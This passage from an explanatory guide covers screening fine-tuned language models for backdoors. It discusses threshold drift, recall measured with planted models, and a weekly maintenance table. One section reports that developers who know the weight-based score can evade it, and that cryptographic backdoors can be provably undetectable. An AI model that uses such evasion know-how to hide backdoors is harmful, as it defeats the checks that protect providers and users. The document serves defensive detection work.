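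The same happens with plants. A screen with a true recall of 85 per cent has a 22 per cent chance of catching at least 45 of 50 plants. If the screener tests it on up to four fresh sets of 50, stopping at the first success, the chance of reaching 45 at least once rises to 63 per cent. It is better to use one set of plants to choose a threshold and another, tested only once, to measure recall.

### What moves the operating point

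Even a well-measured operating point eventually goes out of date. A new base model needs its own clean fine-tunes and its own threshold, and an updated version of an existing base may need them too, even if its name hasn't changed. A new training method can also make a threshold outdated. All of Egler and colleagues' fine-tunes came from supervised training on example answers, but some providers also sell reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores for its answers. A threshold based on supervised fine-tunes may be wrong for reinforcement fine-tunes.

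Customers also change what they train on. Suppose many start training on a new language, and the average diff score of harmless models rises by half a standard deviation. Under the bell-curve assumption, the false alarm rate goes from 1 to 3.4 per cent, or about 340 false alarms a month. Raising the threshold could bring the rate back to 1 per cent, but if the scores of harmful models haven't risen too, recall will fall from 90 to 78 per cent. A separate threshold for fine-tunes in that language would avoid most of this loss.

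A fall in recall is much harder to notice than a rise in false alarms. If the screen stopped catching harmful models altogether, monthly alerts would drop only from about 109 to 100, which is well within normal variation.

### Developers who adapt

Attackers may adapt to the screen. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, weight comparisons and activation comparisons each failed against some deliberate evasions, and no method resisted all of them. Khilar found that a developer who knew exactly how the weight-based score worked could defeat it, in some cases without making the backdoor less effective. These results are another reason to keep the details of the score private and to use more than one type of comparison, though neither guarantees detection.

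Ordinary plants don't adapt to the screen, so it could keep catching 45 of 50 plants while real attackers learned to avoid it. Some plants should come from a trusted team that knows how the screen works and tries to beat it. The screener should report these results separately, because they estimate recall against a well-informed attacker rather than a typical one.

Some backdoors are undetectable even in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that trains a model for a client, such as a bank that wants to assess loan applications. The company keeps a secret key with which it can change any decision by slightly altering the application. The researchers prove two main results:

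- For any model, a backdoor can exist such that nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the original and the backdoored model differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure. This is a limit on behavioural tests, and doesn't rule out finding the backdoor by comparing weights.
- For two simple kinds of neural network, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

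The second result covers two simple networks, neither of which is a language model. Khilar cites later proofs that extend it to pretrained image models and some deeper networks. It is an open question whether the result holds for fine-tuned language models, but a screener can't assume that every backdoor leaves a detectable trace.

These proofs concern a malicious party that controls the training or the finished weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only supply labelled examples is more limited, because the model has to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with this. The attacker and the defender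 both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was very hard.

This favours providers, which run the training themselves, over hubs, where an uploader can alter the weights directly. The advantage is limited because Kaneko's proof excludes some ways of preparing the training data, so it doesn't cover every customer. The proof also assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, whereas a screener usually has none and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor.

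### A maintenance routine

The limits in this table suit the worked example, with about 2,500 uploads a week. They are illustrative and assume that alerts arrive independently.

| Figure to track each week | Normal value | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts this week | 27 | Fewer than 12 or more than 42 |
| Alerts over the last four weeks | 109 | More than 130 |
| Flagged models that fail the audit, over four weeks | 6 | More than 12 |
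| New plants caught, over four weeks | 45 of 50 | Fewer than 40 |
| Weight-based scores of a fixed set of test models | Same as last week | Any score changes |
| Share of uploads with no valid score | Recent average | It doubles |

The weekly limit on alerts detects large rises in the false alarm rate, and the four-week limit also detects smaller ones. If the rate doubled to 2 per cent, alerts would exceed the weekly limit about nine times in ten. If it rose to 1.3 per cent, they would exceed the weekly limit only about one week in ten, but the four-week limit about three times in four. The limit on planted models would rarely raise a needless alarm if recall were 90 per cent, and would detect a fall to 70 per cent about nine times in ten. The planted models have to be new each month, because rescoring old ones can reveal a fault in the software but not a change in what attackers do.

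The screener should also track alerts separately for each base model and training method. If a new base model makes up 5 per cent of uploads and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, it adds only about five alerts a week. Nobody would notice these in the total, but the count for that base model would be five times the normal level.

The screener should recalibrate without waiting for the figures when there is a new base model or version, a new type of adapter or training, or any change to the scoring code. Until the new threshold is ready, the affected models can go straight to the audit. When a limit in the table is exceeded, the screener should find the cause before changing the threshold. For example, a cluster of alerts may come from one popular dataset, and a new version of the auditing agent could change the number of failed audits while the diff screen works as before. The screener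 also shouldn't recalibrate automatically on recent uploads, since nobody has checked that they are harmless.

Old models need rescreening when the detector improves, when investigators discover a new type of attack, or when a base model turns out to be compromised. After a year, the screener in the worked example has about 119,000 unflagged models, 12 of them harmful. A new detector that was as accurate as the old one but made independent errors would find about 11 of the 12 at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and would raise nearly 1,200 false alarms. At 0.1 per cent, it would find about eight and raise 119 false alarms, roughly a normal month's work. The screener could use the stricter threshold for most old models and the looser one for those with the most users.

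Every threshold change needs a written record with the date, the old and new values, the models it applies to, the reason and the person who approved it. The record should also identify the detector version and the clean fine-tunes used to set the new value, and give the expected false alarm rate and recall with their ranges. Before the change takes effect, the screener can apply both thresholds to the same week's uploads and note which models would get a different result. If the new threshold is lower, the screener should also apply it to the stored scores of models that are still available, since some of those models will now count as alerts.
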